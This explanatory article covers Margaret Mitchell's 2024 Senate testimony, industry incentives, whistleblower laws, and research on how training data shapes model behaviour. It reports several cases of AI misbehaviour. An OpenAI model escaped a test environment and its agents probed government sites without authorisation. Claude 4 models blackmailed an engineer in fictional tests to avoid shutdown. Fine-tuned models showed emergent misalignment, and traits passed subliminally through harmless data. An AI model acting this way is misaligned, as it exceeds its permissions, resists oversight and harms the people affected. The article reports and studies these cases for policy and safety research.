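# Margaret Mitchell's September 2024 Senate testimony on the oversight of AI companies

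## The hearing, the witness and what she asked for

On 17 September 2024 Margaret Mitchell, a computer scientist who had founded and co-led Google's Ethical AI research team, testified under oath before a United States Senate subcommittee. The four witnesses at the hearing, "Oversight of AI: Insiders' Perspectives", had worked inside large technology companies or helped to govern one. Mitchell told the senators that companies reward employees for releasing products but seldom for preventing harm. She said that developers do not understand how training data, the text and images a model learns from, shapes what the model does. She wanted the government to fund the missing research and to require companies to document and disclose what they build.

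Mitchell made her case in written testimony, *Oversight of AI* (2024), and in a shorter statement that she read aloud before answering questions. The next day, the news site Tech Policy Press published the statement and her answers in a lightly edited transcript, Hendrix's *Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hosts Hearing on Oversight of AI* (2024).

### The subcommittee and its framework

The Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law covers legal questions about technology and social media, including online privacy and civil rights, according to *Blumenthal & Hawley to Hold Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, from Senator Richard Blumenthal's office. Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the subcommittee. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, was the ranking member, its senior senator from the minority party.

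This was the subcommittee's sixth hearing on AI in the Congress of 2023–2024, and the earlier ones had relied heavily on executives, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied all six and argued that senators adopted the industry's view of AI as hugely beneficial and unstoppable. Leach's appendix labels ten of the 17 witnesses at the first five hearings as coming from the technology industry, including two who are also labeled as academics. Leach's supporting quotations come from those earlier hearings, so the study is better evidence about them than about the September panel. In his opening remarks, Hawley said that the executives had "a very significant financial interest in what they're saying" and that the new witnesses had less reason to paint a rosy picture.

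Blumenthal and Hawley also had a proposal to promote. For a year they had been developing a framework for an AI law, and a law firm's note, Mintz's *Leader Schumer Holds Senate's Inaugural AI Insight Forum* (2023), records that the subcommittee's hearing of 12 September 2023 dealt mainly with it. As Blumenthal summarised it for the witnesses, the framework had these parts:

- a licensing regime for companies that develop high-risk AI, together with transparency requirements
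- an independent oversight body with expertise in AI, which would work with other agencies to administer and enforce the law
- rules on watermarking (marking content as AI-generated, visibly or with a hidden signal) and on telling people when they are dealing with AI
- liability for AI companies whose products breach privacy, violate civil rights or cause other harm

Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana asked what good a licence would do. David Evan Harris, a former Meta employee on the panel, compared it to licences in law and medicine, where people who violate the profession's code can no longer practise. Blumenthal thanked the witnesses for supporting the framework, which was still a set of principles, but said he would not hold them to supporting the bill, because the text was not ready.

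### Mitchell's career as she told it

Mitchell's doctorate was in natural language generation, the production of text by computer, which she told the senators was "once a niche area". About ten years before the hearing, she was a researcher at Microsoft. By her account, neural networks had been largely theoretical until then, but had begun to work because computing power had grown. She helped to connect computer vision to language, so that a phone could use its camera to describe a scene to a blind person. The method needed a lot of data and computing power. She admitted to keeping a secret cluster of eight graphics processors in a closet. Like her colleagues, she trained her systems on blog posts, social media conversations and online photo albums.

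In 2015 Mitchell gave her system a series of photographs of a huge explosion from a Flickr album. The system commented on how great it was. The photographs showed the Buncefield fire, which injured dozens of people after leaking petrol ignited at an English oil storage terminal. Mitchell attributed the response to a bias towards positive sentiment in the training data. This is plausible, since people tend to post photographs of things they enjoyed, but she reported no test that isolates the cause, so the episode is best read as an example that changed her mind. She concluded that the people building these systems were overlooking how their work could cause harm once in use. The story appears only in her written testimony. In her spoken statement she said that she had begun working on ethical AI around 2015, troubled by how developers collected data and by the biases in it.

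She joined Google in 2016 and began to study bias in data. She found that collecting more data tended to reproduce the same skews. She started the Ethical AI team with what she called "the kindness and support of Google executives" and hired Timnit Gebru to lead it with her. She and her colleagues there introduced model cards, short documents that state a model's intended uses and its performance for different groups of people. She also co-wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper on the risks of very large language models. She cited the paper to the senators as an example of studying harms in advance.

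By the time of the hearing, Mitchell was chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share models and datasets. The committee's witness list gave her old title, "Former Staff Research Scientist, Google AI", and Blumenthal said she was appearing in her personal capacity. Harris criticised her employer during the hearing. Runway, another AI company, had removed its copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator whose training data, Harris said, contained thousands of images of child sexual abuse. He said Hugging Face still hosted other versions, but that he did not expect Mitchell to answer for the company. She replied that she had not known and offered to follow up. Hawley's point about vested interests therefore needs qualifying in her case, because she worked for a business with a stake in how Congress would treat openly shared models.

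### What she left out

Neither version of the testimony mentions how Mitchell left Google. In the written version, she describes her work there and then writes, "I have since continued my work".

Google dismissed Mitchell on 19 February 2021. The dispute began in December 2020, when Gebru left after managers objected to the *Stochastic Parrots* paper. Google said that Gebru had resigned, while Gebru said that she had been fired. In January 2021 Axios reported that Google had locked Mitchell's account and was investigating her, and that she had been using automated scripts to search her messages for examples of discriminatory treatment of Gebru. Reuters reported the dismissal the following month. Google said its review found that Mitchell had violated its code of conduct and security policies, including by removing confidential documents and other employees' private data. Mitchell said that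 she had tried to use her position to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about Gebru's firing. The two accounts are compatible, since copying files can break a rule and also give an employer an opportunity to remove a critic. The news reports do not establish which was the deciding reason.

This history does not match Blumenthal's remark during the questions that all the witnesses "have left companies, AI companies based on concerns about commitment to safety". Mitchell had raised concerns, but she did not leave over them, and she did not correct him. Later in the hearing Blumenthal more loosely described the witnesses as insiders who had left companies "or disassociated yourself with them in one way or another", which does fit her case. Someone who read only her testimony would not learn that she had been in open conflict with Google. Some will discount her criticism of the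 industry because of that conflict, though witnesses from OpenAI and Meta, who had no part in it, described similar pressures.

### Four gaps and two kinds of remedy

Mitchell organised her written testimony around four things that she thought AI development lacked, and she read out nearly the same list at the hearing:

1. Research on how a model's inputs affect its outputs. Developers have no standard practice for measuring what is in their training data, she wrote, and no mature science that connects it to a model's later behaviour.
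2. Rigorous measurement of data, models and whole systems. Researchers test models but pay little attention to the data, and they often choose measures of success without asking who will use the system and where.
3. Due diligence and foresight, starting before development. Foresight is her word for working out in advance who will use a system, whom it will affect, in what settings, and what could go wrong. Due diligence is the research and risk analysis that informs whether to build or release the system at all, and with what safeguards.
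4. Transparency throughout a system's life, including after release. This need not mean telling everyone everything, since some details could go only to accredited organisations.

She said that significant progress on the first two and the practice of the third had not "organically emerged" from industry or academia, and she asked the government to help bring them about. She described herself as a leading expert on transparency who could explain what it might take to close the gap between companies' internal practice and public accountability. Much of her diagnosis is based on what she saw in more than ten years in the industry.

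She asked for two kinds of remedy. The first was public money for research, through grants and support for agencies. She named four uses for it: measuring how inputs change a model's behaviour, designing evaluations that take account of social effects, handling private information and preventing harm from intimate images made or shared without consent, and building datasets with proper consent, licensing and payment. When Senator Dick Durbin asked whether government could regulate an industry whose technology it could not match, she cited grants from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which had helped make machine translation good enough for people to talk without a common language. She suggested that government could do the same for problems the market leaves alone. The argument is stronger for measurement research, which any company could use but none has much reason to fund, than for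 getting companies to act on the findings.

She proposed the other remedy, mandatory documentation and disclosure, for that second task. Under the two headings she made more specific requests, including steady funding for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and voluntary standards; labels on AI-generated media; stronger protection for whistleblowers; and some form of redress for people whom AI harms. She added a "strong caveat" that she was not a regulator and saw less of the regulatory landscape than the senators did.

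Her requests overlap with the Blumenthal–Hawley framework on transparency, labelling and, less clearly, liability. But she did not ask for licences, and she was the only one of the four witnesses who did not endorse the framework by name.

### The four witnesses compared

The witnesses differed most in what they feared. Toner (2024), in *Written testimony of Helen Toner*, focused on artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely AI about as capable as a human. She wrote that many people inside the leading companies thought it achievable within 10 or 20 years, and some within one to three, but that nobody had a sound method for measuring progress towards it or controlling the result. Saunders (2024), in *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, thought it plausible that someone could build AGI in as little as three years. He added that for long periods at OpenAI, security flaws would have let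 him or hundreds of other engineers steal the company's most advanced systems, including GPT-4. Asked for a forecast, he told Blumenthal he had put the chance of something catastrophically dangerous within about three years at 10% or more.

Harris discussed more immediate harms, such as faked election material and the abuse of children. Harris (2024) also warned that lobbyists weaken bills at the last minute by changing every "shall" to "may", which makes compliance voluntary. Mitchell focused on the ordinary practice of building AI, and she doubted that "human-level intelligence" was a clear enough idea to plan around.

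| Witness | Experience | Main worry | Main remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toner | OpenAI board, 2021–2023 | A race to human-level AI without the science to measure or control it | Transparency rules, research, outside audits |
| Saunders | OpenAI technical staff, three years | Catastrophe from AGI after rushed testing and weak security | Outside testing, safe channels for whistleblowers, independent oversight |
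| Harris | Facebook and Meta, 2018–2023 | Self-regulation that fails, with harm to elections and children | Binding law, liability, licensing, marks of origin on AI content |
| Mitchell | Microsoft, Google, Hugging Face | Systems built without knowledge of their data or thought for their effects | Research funding, required documentation and disclosure |

On policy they were much closer. All four said that commercial pressure pushes companies to move fast, so government should set requirements from outside. They also wanted companies to disclose more. When Blumenthal asked at the end whether regulation would hold back innovation, each said that well-designed rules need not, though Mitchell called her own view "perhaps" naive. Harris explained the agreement by saying that, at conferences with researchers who feared AI could wipe out humanity, he had found that they wanted almost the same laws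 as he did. Mitchell wrote that she believed the solutions for present harms and for long-term existential risk were "largely the same". *How to Conduct AI Oversight*, an attendee's account from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, highlighted the witnesses' insistence that it was not too late to act.

The witnesses' agreement should carry somewhat less weight because the panel included no serving executive of the large AI developers and nobody who opposed regulation. No witness was there to argue that the proposed rules would cost too much or fail. Kennedy's short questions about licences and liability came closest to raising those objections.

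### The surviving record

Senate committees often publish a printed volume after a hearing, sometimes with witnesses' written answers to questions that senators send later. Neither a printed volume nor written answers from Mitchell or the other witnesses appear to be publicly available for this hearing. In August 2026, the hearing page, Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024), had only the four written testimonies and the video. Blumenthal adjourned without mentioning further questions, but senators can submit them anyway.

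A volume for the September hearing may still appear. The one for the subcommittee's April 2024 hearing on election deepfakes, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024), numbered S. Hrg. 118–573, has a file production date of July 2025, about fifteen months after that hearing. For now, the spoken half of Mitchell's testimony depends on the video and the Tech Policy Press transcript, which has evident errors, including "Providence" for "provenance" in one exchange and "GPT-01" for OpenAI's o1 model.

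## Why company incentives work against safety, and what whistleblowers face

Mitchell based her request for outside rules largely on a claim about career incentives. In her written testimony, she recalled that promotions and raises at Google pushed workers to "launch" as much as possible, meaning to release products or other finished items. This gave them little reason to bring in people with other expertise or to study how a system would affect people. Model cards were partly her way around this problem, because a team could count releasing one as a launch.

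### The promotion argument

She gave the fullest version when Blumenthal asked whether companies reward employees for better safety features or for racing to market. Put in order, her argument in Hendrix's transcript runs like this:

1. Companies promote people for what they launch.
2. A harm that someone prevents leaves nothing to show. Nobody earns promotion for "the bad headlines that never exist", and nobody can prove that the harm would have happened.
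3. People who work on safety and ethics therefore rise more slowly than their peers.
4. Fewer of them become leaders.
5. Leaders set a company's norms, so the norms do not change.

The written testimony includes only the first two of these steps. With the other three, the complaint about unfair reviews also explains why companies fail to correct themselves, because a company that undervalues prevention keeps choosing leaders who undervalue it too.

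The third step doesn't necessarily follow from the second. A computer security team also can't point to the break-ins it prevented, but it can count the flaws it found and fixed. Managers could similarly credit safety staff for problems caught before release or designs changed on their advice. Reviewing work by visible results is therefore a habit that a company could drop if it wanted to. The last step also has exceptions, since founders and senior people hired from outside can bring norms with them without having been promoted within the company.

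Harris supported the second step with a story from his early days on Facebook's civic integrity team. A friend of a friend told him the work sounded interesting but people on such teams "can never show impact" in their performance reviews. He heard versions of this across the industry. He had also heard of people having to say whether their work had reduced public relations emergencies, which he thought impossible to demonstrate. These accounts are second-hand, but they closely match Mitchell's and come from a different company.

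Independent research from before the hearing found similar problems. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) studied technology workers whose job was to bring AI ethics into product development. These workers struggled to get attention for ethics at companies organised around product launches. They also found ethics hard to quantify, while their companies rewarded progress on metrics, and frequent reorganisations broke up the working relationships they depended on. The researchers concluded that workers took on great personal risk when they raised ethical problems, especially if they came from marginalised backgrounds.

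This is good evidence for the first two steps, because the researchers found the same pressures without relying on Mitchell. It is weaker for the third and fourth, because a qualitative study can show how people experience their jobs but can't establish how much more slowly they advance, and none of the four witnesses gave promotion rates. A direct test would use the companies' records to compare the advancement of safety staff and product staff who joined at the same level.

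### Safety teams and the decisions they miss

Mitchell also told Blumenthal that companies find it helpful to have responsible-AI and trust-and-safety teams "so that they can tell senators that they have them", but that these teams are "usually left out of the room" for critical decisions about development. This could be true even if promotion were fair, because a well-paid, senior safety researcher can still hear about a product too late to change it.

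Toner described how that happens. A company can bring its safety team in at the start, when people are still deciding what a product should be, or hand it something a couple of weeks before the launch and ask it to do its best. She said she was drawing on reports from across the industry, not on a particular case at OpenAI. Her specific example was Microsoft's launch of GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without the approval of the deployment safety board. OpenAI and Microsoft had set up the board to coordinate the release of OpenAI's products.

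Saunders said that OpenAI often set a release date and told customers about it before deciding how much safety work to do, and that office politics affected the decision. OpenAI also had a goal of "maintaining research velocity", so it was reluctant to adopt security measures that would make more work for researchers. The leaders and many members of its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people, resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed. Harris said that the two safety teams he had worked on at Meta no longer existed either.

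These examples show that companies have overridden, denied resources to, or closed safety teams, but they don't justify Mitchell's use of "usually". Toner also gave a more generous account than Mitchell's remark about senators would suggest. Hawley read Toner a passage in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the subcommittee about extensive testing and outside review before each release. She answered that one could accurately describe the company's activities that way. She worried about how much testing was enough, who decided, and what incentives they had. On her account, the teams do real work but can't delay a launch.

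Newer reporting suggests that the problem continued after the hearing. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relay a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing in order to keep releases on schedule. Saunders had described something very similar two years earlier.

Promotion rules may matter less than competition between companies. Harris told the senators that Facebook voluntarily reduced the number of viral videos on its platforms in 2018 and TikTok filled the gap, and that Facebook and Instagram were now fighting to win back users with much the same kind of video. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing AI development.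 They wrote that each company was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. If they are right, a company that rewrote its promotion criteria would still be under pressure to keep up with its rivals. Mitchell's diagnosis misses this pressure, but it strengthens her case for requirements that apply to every company.

### Companies that did slow down

Public failures are expensive, so executives have a selfish reason to pay for prevention. Events at OpenAI in 2026 lend this objection some support. During a cybersecurity evaluation, one of its models broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of other companies, including Hugging Face, Mitchell's employer. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it forced OpenAI to pause model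 training. In September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into or probed US and Australian government websites without authorisation. Lau and colleagues report that the company paused training of its most capable models on 25 September and announced three days later that it would not release the newest one, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns.

So failures hurt companies and can change their decisions quickly. But OpenAI paused only after something had gone wrong, a pattern Mitchell calls "rapid hindsight" in her written testimony. A breach also makes prevention easier to justify for a while, because safety staff can point to a real headline. Her second step is therefore weakest just after a disaster and gets stronger as time passes without another.

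The age of her evidence is another problem. Mitchell's time at Google ended in 2021, before ChatGPT, and she based her wider claim about the industry partly on conversations with friends at other companies. Harris left Meta in 2023 and Saunders left OpenAI in February 2024, so the hearing did include more recent evidence. The reports from 2026 add evidence about rushed releases and ignored warnings, but not about promotion, and they contain little about Google, the company she knew best.

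Anthropic's decision to delay its next model is the hardest case for her argument to explain. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It did so to improve the model's alignment, roughly how reliably it acts as its developers intend, and the security of its weights, the files someone would need to steal to copy it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that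 the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance its models to alignment and related work.

If Amodei's account is right, Anthropic made a real sacrifice to prevent harms that may never have happened, and it did so without being forced by bad press of its own. Mitchell's argument would predict otherwise if it applied to every AI company. But this decision came from the top, so it doesn't refute her argument as a claim about how ordinary employees get ahead. The careers of the 100 or so reassigned employees offer a better test of that claim. If in two years they have advanced as fast as colleagues who kept working on capabilities, the third step of her argument doesn't hold at Anthropic.

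Some forecasters want a far longer slowdown. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement.

Anthropic separately committed to waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that this wait would delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers would keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse.

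Both responses address a different question from Mitchell's. A six-week delay could make one model much safer while hardly changing when someone builds a dangerous one. Still, the responses suggest that a single company can achieve little by restraint. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had made a related point to Fortune (2026) about earlier slowdowns, calling for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions. A company can also end a voluntary delay whenever it chooses, and outsiders have few ways to check what it did with the time.

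### Reporting a danger from inside a company

An employee who can't change a decision from within can still tell someone outside the company, but Mitchell told the senators that hardly anyone in the industry knows how. While studying ethics, she had tried to work out on her own when a worker could legally blow the whistle and when doing so would break a non-disclosure agreement. She described a worker alone against a rich company whose lawyers "are set up to harm you if you make the smallest move incorrectly". The worker might lose the job and then be unable to afford a lawyer.

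Her written testimony adds a legal reason for staying quiet. Most American workers are employed at will, which means an employer can dismiss them for almost any reason, or for none. The law forbids firing someone for whistleblowing, but a company can give another reason. Mitchell concluded that this made existing protections "virtually meaningless, as far as I can understand". She was right to hedge, since she is not a lawyer and workers do sometimes win retaliation cases, but the difficulty is real. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes an OpenAI safety executive whom the company fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. OpenAI said that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections. As with Mitchell's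 own dismissal, outsiders can't tell who is right, and neither can colleagues who are wondering whether to speak up.

Toner pointed out that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, but few rules apply to AI development, so much of the conduct that worries insiders is legal. Better guidance would not close this gap. A worker who thinks a model is dangerous would have to guess whether the problem counts as, say, a financial matter for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. Saunders therefore asked for protection that also covers reports of suspected harm or risk to society.

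Contracts can also silence people. When Saunders resigned from OpenAI, he found that the company gave every departing employee an agreement not to criticise it or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign would lose all their equity in the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, another OpenAI researcher, refused, risking nearly $2 million. Sayidali and colleagues write that the company backed down after press coverage and that the law had offered him little protection.

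### What new laws would change

Mitchell asked for a government-supported body that workers could report to, somewhere to get advice before deciding whether to report, stronger protection against retaliation, and clear information inside companies, perhaps as part of new employees' orientation. She also wanted senior leaders to make clear that they support whistleblowing. Her model was finance, where workers can go to the SEC.

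Three measures since the hearing address parts of this problem. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, S. 1792, is a bipartisan Senate bill led by Senator Chuck Grassley of Iowa. Its co-sponsors include Hawley, Amy Klobuchar and Marsha Blackburn, who all questioned the witnesses at the hearing. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, is a wider law on the most advanced AI models, with a section on whistleblowers. The Office of Rep. Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026) announced the third, which concerns the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency that enforces consumer protection and antitrust law in many industries.

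| | S. 1792 | SB 53 | FTC Whistleblower Act of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who it covers | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Employees of frontier AI developers whose job includes handling the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees at workplaces under the FTC's jurisdiction |
| What they can report | Breaches of federal law involving AI, poor responses to substantial and specific dangers, and security gaps that could let someone steal advanced AI | Dangers from catastrophic risks, and breaches of SB 53 itself | Breaches of consumer protection and antitrust law |
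| To whom | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or people inside the company with power to act | California's attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with power to act | The FTC |
| Remedies | Reinstatement, double back pay with interest, compensation including legal costs | Court orders to stop retaliation, and legal fees for workers who win | Protection from retaliation, and incentives to come forward |
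| Status | Bill, introduced May 2025 | Law, in force since January 2026 | Bill, introduced 9 October 2026 |

S. 1792 comes closest to addressing Toner's and Saunders's concerns, because it would protect workers who report a serious danger even when no law was broken. Saunders's complaint about OpenAI's weak security would probably qualify. The bill also addresses disguised retaliation. A worker first complains to the Labor Department and can seek a jury trial in federal court if the department has not decided within 180 days. The worker has to show only that the report contributed to the dismissal. The employer must then produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. A company could still invent a reason for the dismissal, but it would have a harder time defending it.

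The bill's central definition has a flaw. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill, but they point out in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that it protects reports of a "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger, whereas the comparable law for federal employees protects reports of the danger itself. A worker might therefore have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company handled it badly, and the company could cite almost any response in its defence. They also note that the bill does not cover breaches of state AI laws, or researchers at independent organisations that test a company's models under a partnership.

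The bill would only partly solve the problem of exit agreements. No contract could waive a worker's rights under it, so OpenAI could not have used one to stop Saunders from going to Congress. But the bill doesn't protect statements to the press or the public. Gitau and colleagues also want it to mention equity explicitly, because courts have not settled how to treat shares that an employee hasn't fully earned. A researcher in Kokotajlo's position might still have had to choose between keeping the money and warning the public.

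SB 53 is narrower but is already law. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Many of the harms Mitchell worried about, such as a model that discriminates or exposes private information, would fall well below that threshold. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed who qualifies for protection. An engineer outside the safety team who found a danger might not be eligible, though that engineer could be best placed to see it. SB 53 goes further than S. 1792 on informing staff. Developers must tell covered employees about their rights, and the largest must provide an anonymous internal channel for reports.

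The FTC bill resembles Mitchell's financial model most closely, with one agency to report to and a reward for reporting. It would apply well beyond AI, but it would cover only reports of consumer protection or antitrust violations, so it would not close the gap Toner described. Neither S. 1792 nor SB 53 creates the advice line Mitchell wanted, where a worker could describe a hypothetical problem and ask what to do.

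Progress in Congress has been slow. Legisletter's *S. 1792*, a bill tracker last updated in June 2026, shows no action since the Senate referred the bill to its health and labor committee on the day it was introduced. That same month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. A draft House bill, the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), includes a section on retaliation against AI whistleblowers.

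Jacob Coxon, the insider who seems to have influenced senators most in 2026, used none of these channels. In September Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the companies were "gambling with our lives". LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, cites a report that the resignation was a large part of why Klobuchar and two Republican senators, Ted Cruz and John Thune, were negotiating an AI safety bill. Later that month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two other AI safety bills.

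## Predicting a model's behaviour from its training data

Whistleblowers can only report dangers they know about, and the first gap Mitchell listed was the lack of science developers could use to understand how their training data affects a model.

When Senator Alex Padilla asked Mitchell to explain the problem in simple terms, she compared building a model to baking a cake, with the data as the ingredients and training as the cooking. In Hendrix's transcript, she said that bakers know roughly what an extra egg will do, but AI developers have no recipes and no deep understanding of what each ingredient contributes.

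### The proposed science

In her written testimony, Mitchell outlined research that would work roughly like this:

1. Measure what is in the training data.
2. Change the data in controlled ways and see how the model changes. Researchers call this an ablation study.
3. Repeat the tests as models get larger.
4. Use the results to predict how new models will behave, and choose data that suits their intended use.

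Mitchell based her case for this research on two claims. The first is that a model will probably be able to produce content similar to its training data, such as pictures of children, instructions for bombs or discriminatory views. She wrote that researchers agree on this, because it is the whole point of training. The second is that a model is unlikely to behave harmfully if its training data contains nothing similar. She applied this even to a worldwide catastrophe in which an AI activates weapons and lies about it, which she thought "most likely when there is similar content in the training data".

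In a "Minor Note", Mitchell conceded that researchers disagree about whether models can produce things that are absent from their training data. The disagreement is more important than that title suggests, because if models often do this, a developer could search a dataset thoroughly, find nothing dangerous and still end up with a dangerous model.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes the kind of experiment Mitchell wanted. The researchers trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They trained some on ordinary web text and others on the same text without documents related to biological threats. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents used in the main stage of training. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

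On one test of biothreat-related knowledge, the filtered models did no better than guessing, while their general knowledge did not decline. They also relearned the material slowly when the researchers trained them on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of it. This supports Mitchell's view that developers can control what a model knows by choosing its data.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information when a prompt supplied it, so a model with web search could find what its developers had removed. Filtering also seems to work less well on attitudes than on facts. Two other teams removed toxic or harmful text from training data, and some of their models became easier to trick into giving harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise knowledge comes from a small number of documents, whereas a tendency such as toxicity doesn't depend on such knowledge. If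 so, Mitchell was wrong to treat bomb instructions and discriminatory views as the same kind of ingredient.

The researchers also trained models on documents full of false biology, hoping to confuse them about biological threats. This often raised the filtered models' test scores, which would have been hard to predict from the data. The researchers suspect that the documents helped the models guess. They tested only one size of model, which leaves out Mitchell's third step.

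### The Bengali dispute

Mitchell cited a Google blog post about PaLM, a large language model, as an example of a company misunderstanding its own data. Google wrote that PaLM had "never seen parallel sentences between Bengali and English", meaning the same sentence in both languages, but could translate between them. She doubted that PaLM had seen none, because developers generally don't know their data well enough to be sure.

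*Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (2023) had already given Mitchell good reason for doubt. It found more than 30 million translation pairs in PaLM's training data, across at least 44 languages, which nobody had added on purpose. The total doesn't show how many were in Bengali. Models smaller than PaLM translated substantially worse when trained without such pairs, but the difference shrank as the models got larger.

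This finding makes Google's statement look careless, but it doesn't show that a large model needs translated sentences to learn to translate. In her appendix, Mitchell denies that a model could translate into Bengali "without ever having seen Bengali", which is a different claim from Google's. Google had said only that PaLM hadn't seen translations, which would also be true of a model that had read a lot of Bengali and a lot of English separately.

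### Misbehaviour that spreads

Research since the hearing has made it harder to defend Mitchell's other claim, that a model needs similar content in its training data to behave harmfully. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. Afterwards the model praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice, though the fine-tuning data contained no examples of either.

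Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and showed that training on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance also produces it. A model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when asked how to make money quickly. Subtly wrong advice, which is harder to find by inspection, had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice.

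Mitchell could reply that GPT-4o's pre-training data included a lot of web text about villains. Research by Wang and colleagues supports this. They found a pattern of activity inside the model that corresponded to a "toxic persona". Strengthening the pattern made a normal model misbehave, and weakening it made a misbehaving model act normally.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) then looked for the source of similar patterns in four open models. The strongest matches among a million web documents included recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents didn't reliably make models misbehave, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that an AI had written from the same content did. Format or style therefore matters as well as subject, so a list of a dataset's topics would not be enough to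 predict how a model will behave.

The amount of bad data doesn't reliably predict a model's behaviour either. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. With 20% insecure code, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard test questions, but the rate rose to 22.3% when the researchers told it to format its answers as code. Under that instruction, the average rate increased with the share of insecure code, but the rate on some questions peaked and then fell, so adding more of an ingredient, in Mitchell's terms, sometimes reduced its effect.

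Better predictions may require measuring the model as well as the data. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could help predict how well it would behave on particular questions afterwards.

### Traits hidden in harmless data

*Subliminal Learning* (2025), by Cloud and colleagues, poses a harder problem for Mitchell's approach. The researchers told a "teacher" model that it loved cats and had it continue lists of numbers. They threw out any response that contained anything other than numbers, then trained a "student" model on the rest. The student became more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal, though its training data never mentioned cats.

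*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reproduced the effect with computer code after removing references to cats. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reproduced it with paraphrases of ordinary text. A preference for dolphins rose by 19 percentage points when the text was unrelated to dolphins, and by 18 when it contradicted the preference.

Having a favourite animal is harmless, but a dangerous trait might spread in the same way. It is unclear how easily this could happen in practice. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect disappeared when they retrained the whole model instead of using LoRA, which uses less computing power by training only a small add-on. The effect also tended to weaken or disappear if the model's standing instructions changed between training and testing. However, *Subliminal Steering*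 (2026) reports success with full retraining in a variant where researchers directly alter the teacher's internal activity.

Most of the evidence involves a teacher and student that started as the same model. Developers could therefore use a record of which model generated a dataset to identify a risk they would miss by reading the dataset. Mitchell's proposal would have to cover the origin of data as well as its content.

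### Stories about AI

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) offers the best support for Mitchell's view that harmful behaviour comes from similar content in the training data. It examines why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional tests to avoid being shut down, and concludes that their safety training, mostly conversations, hadn't prepared them to act on their own using software tools. The models fell back on what they had learned in pre-training about how AIs behave, probably from science fiction.

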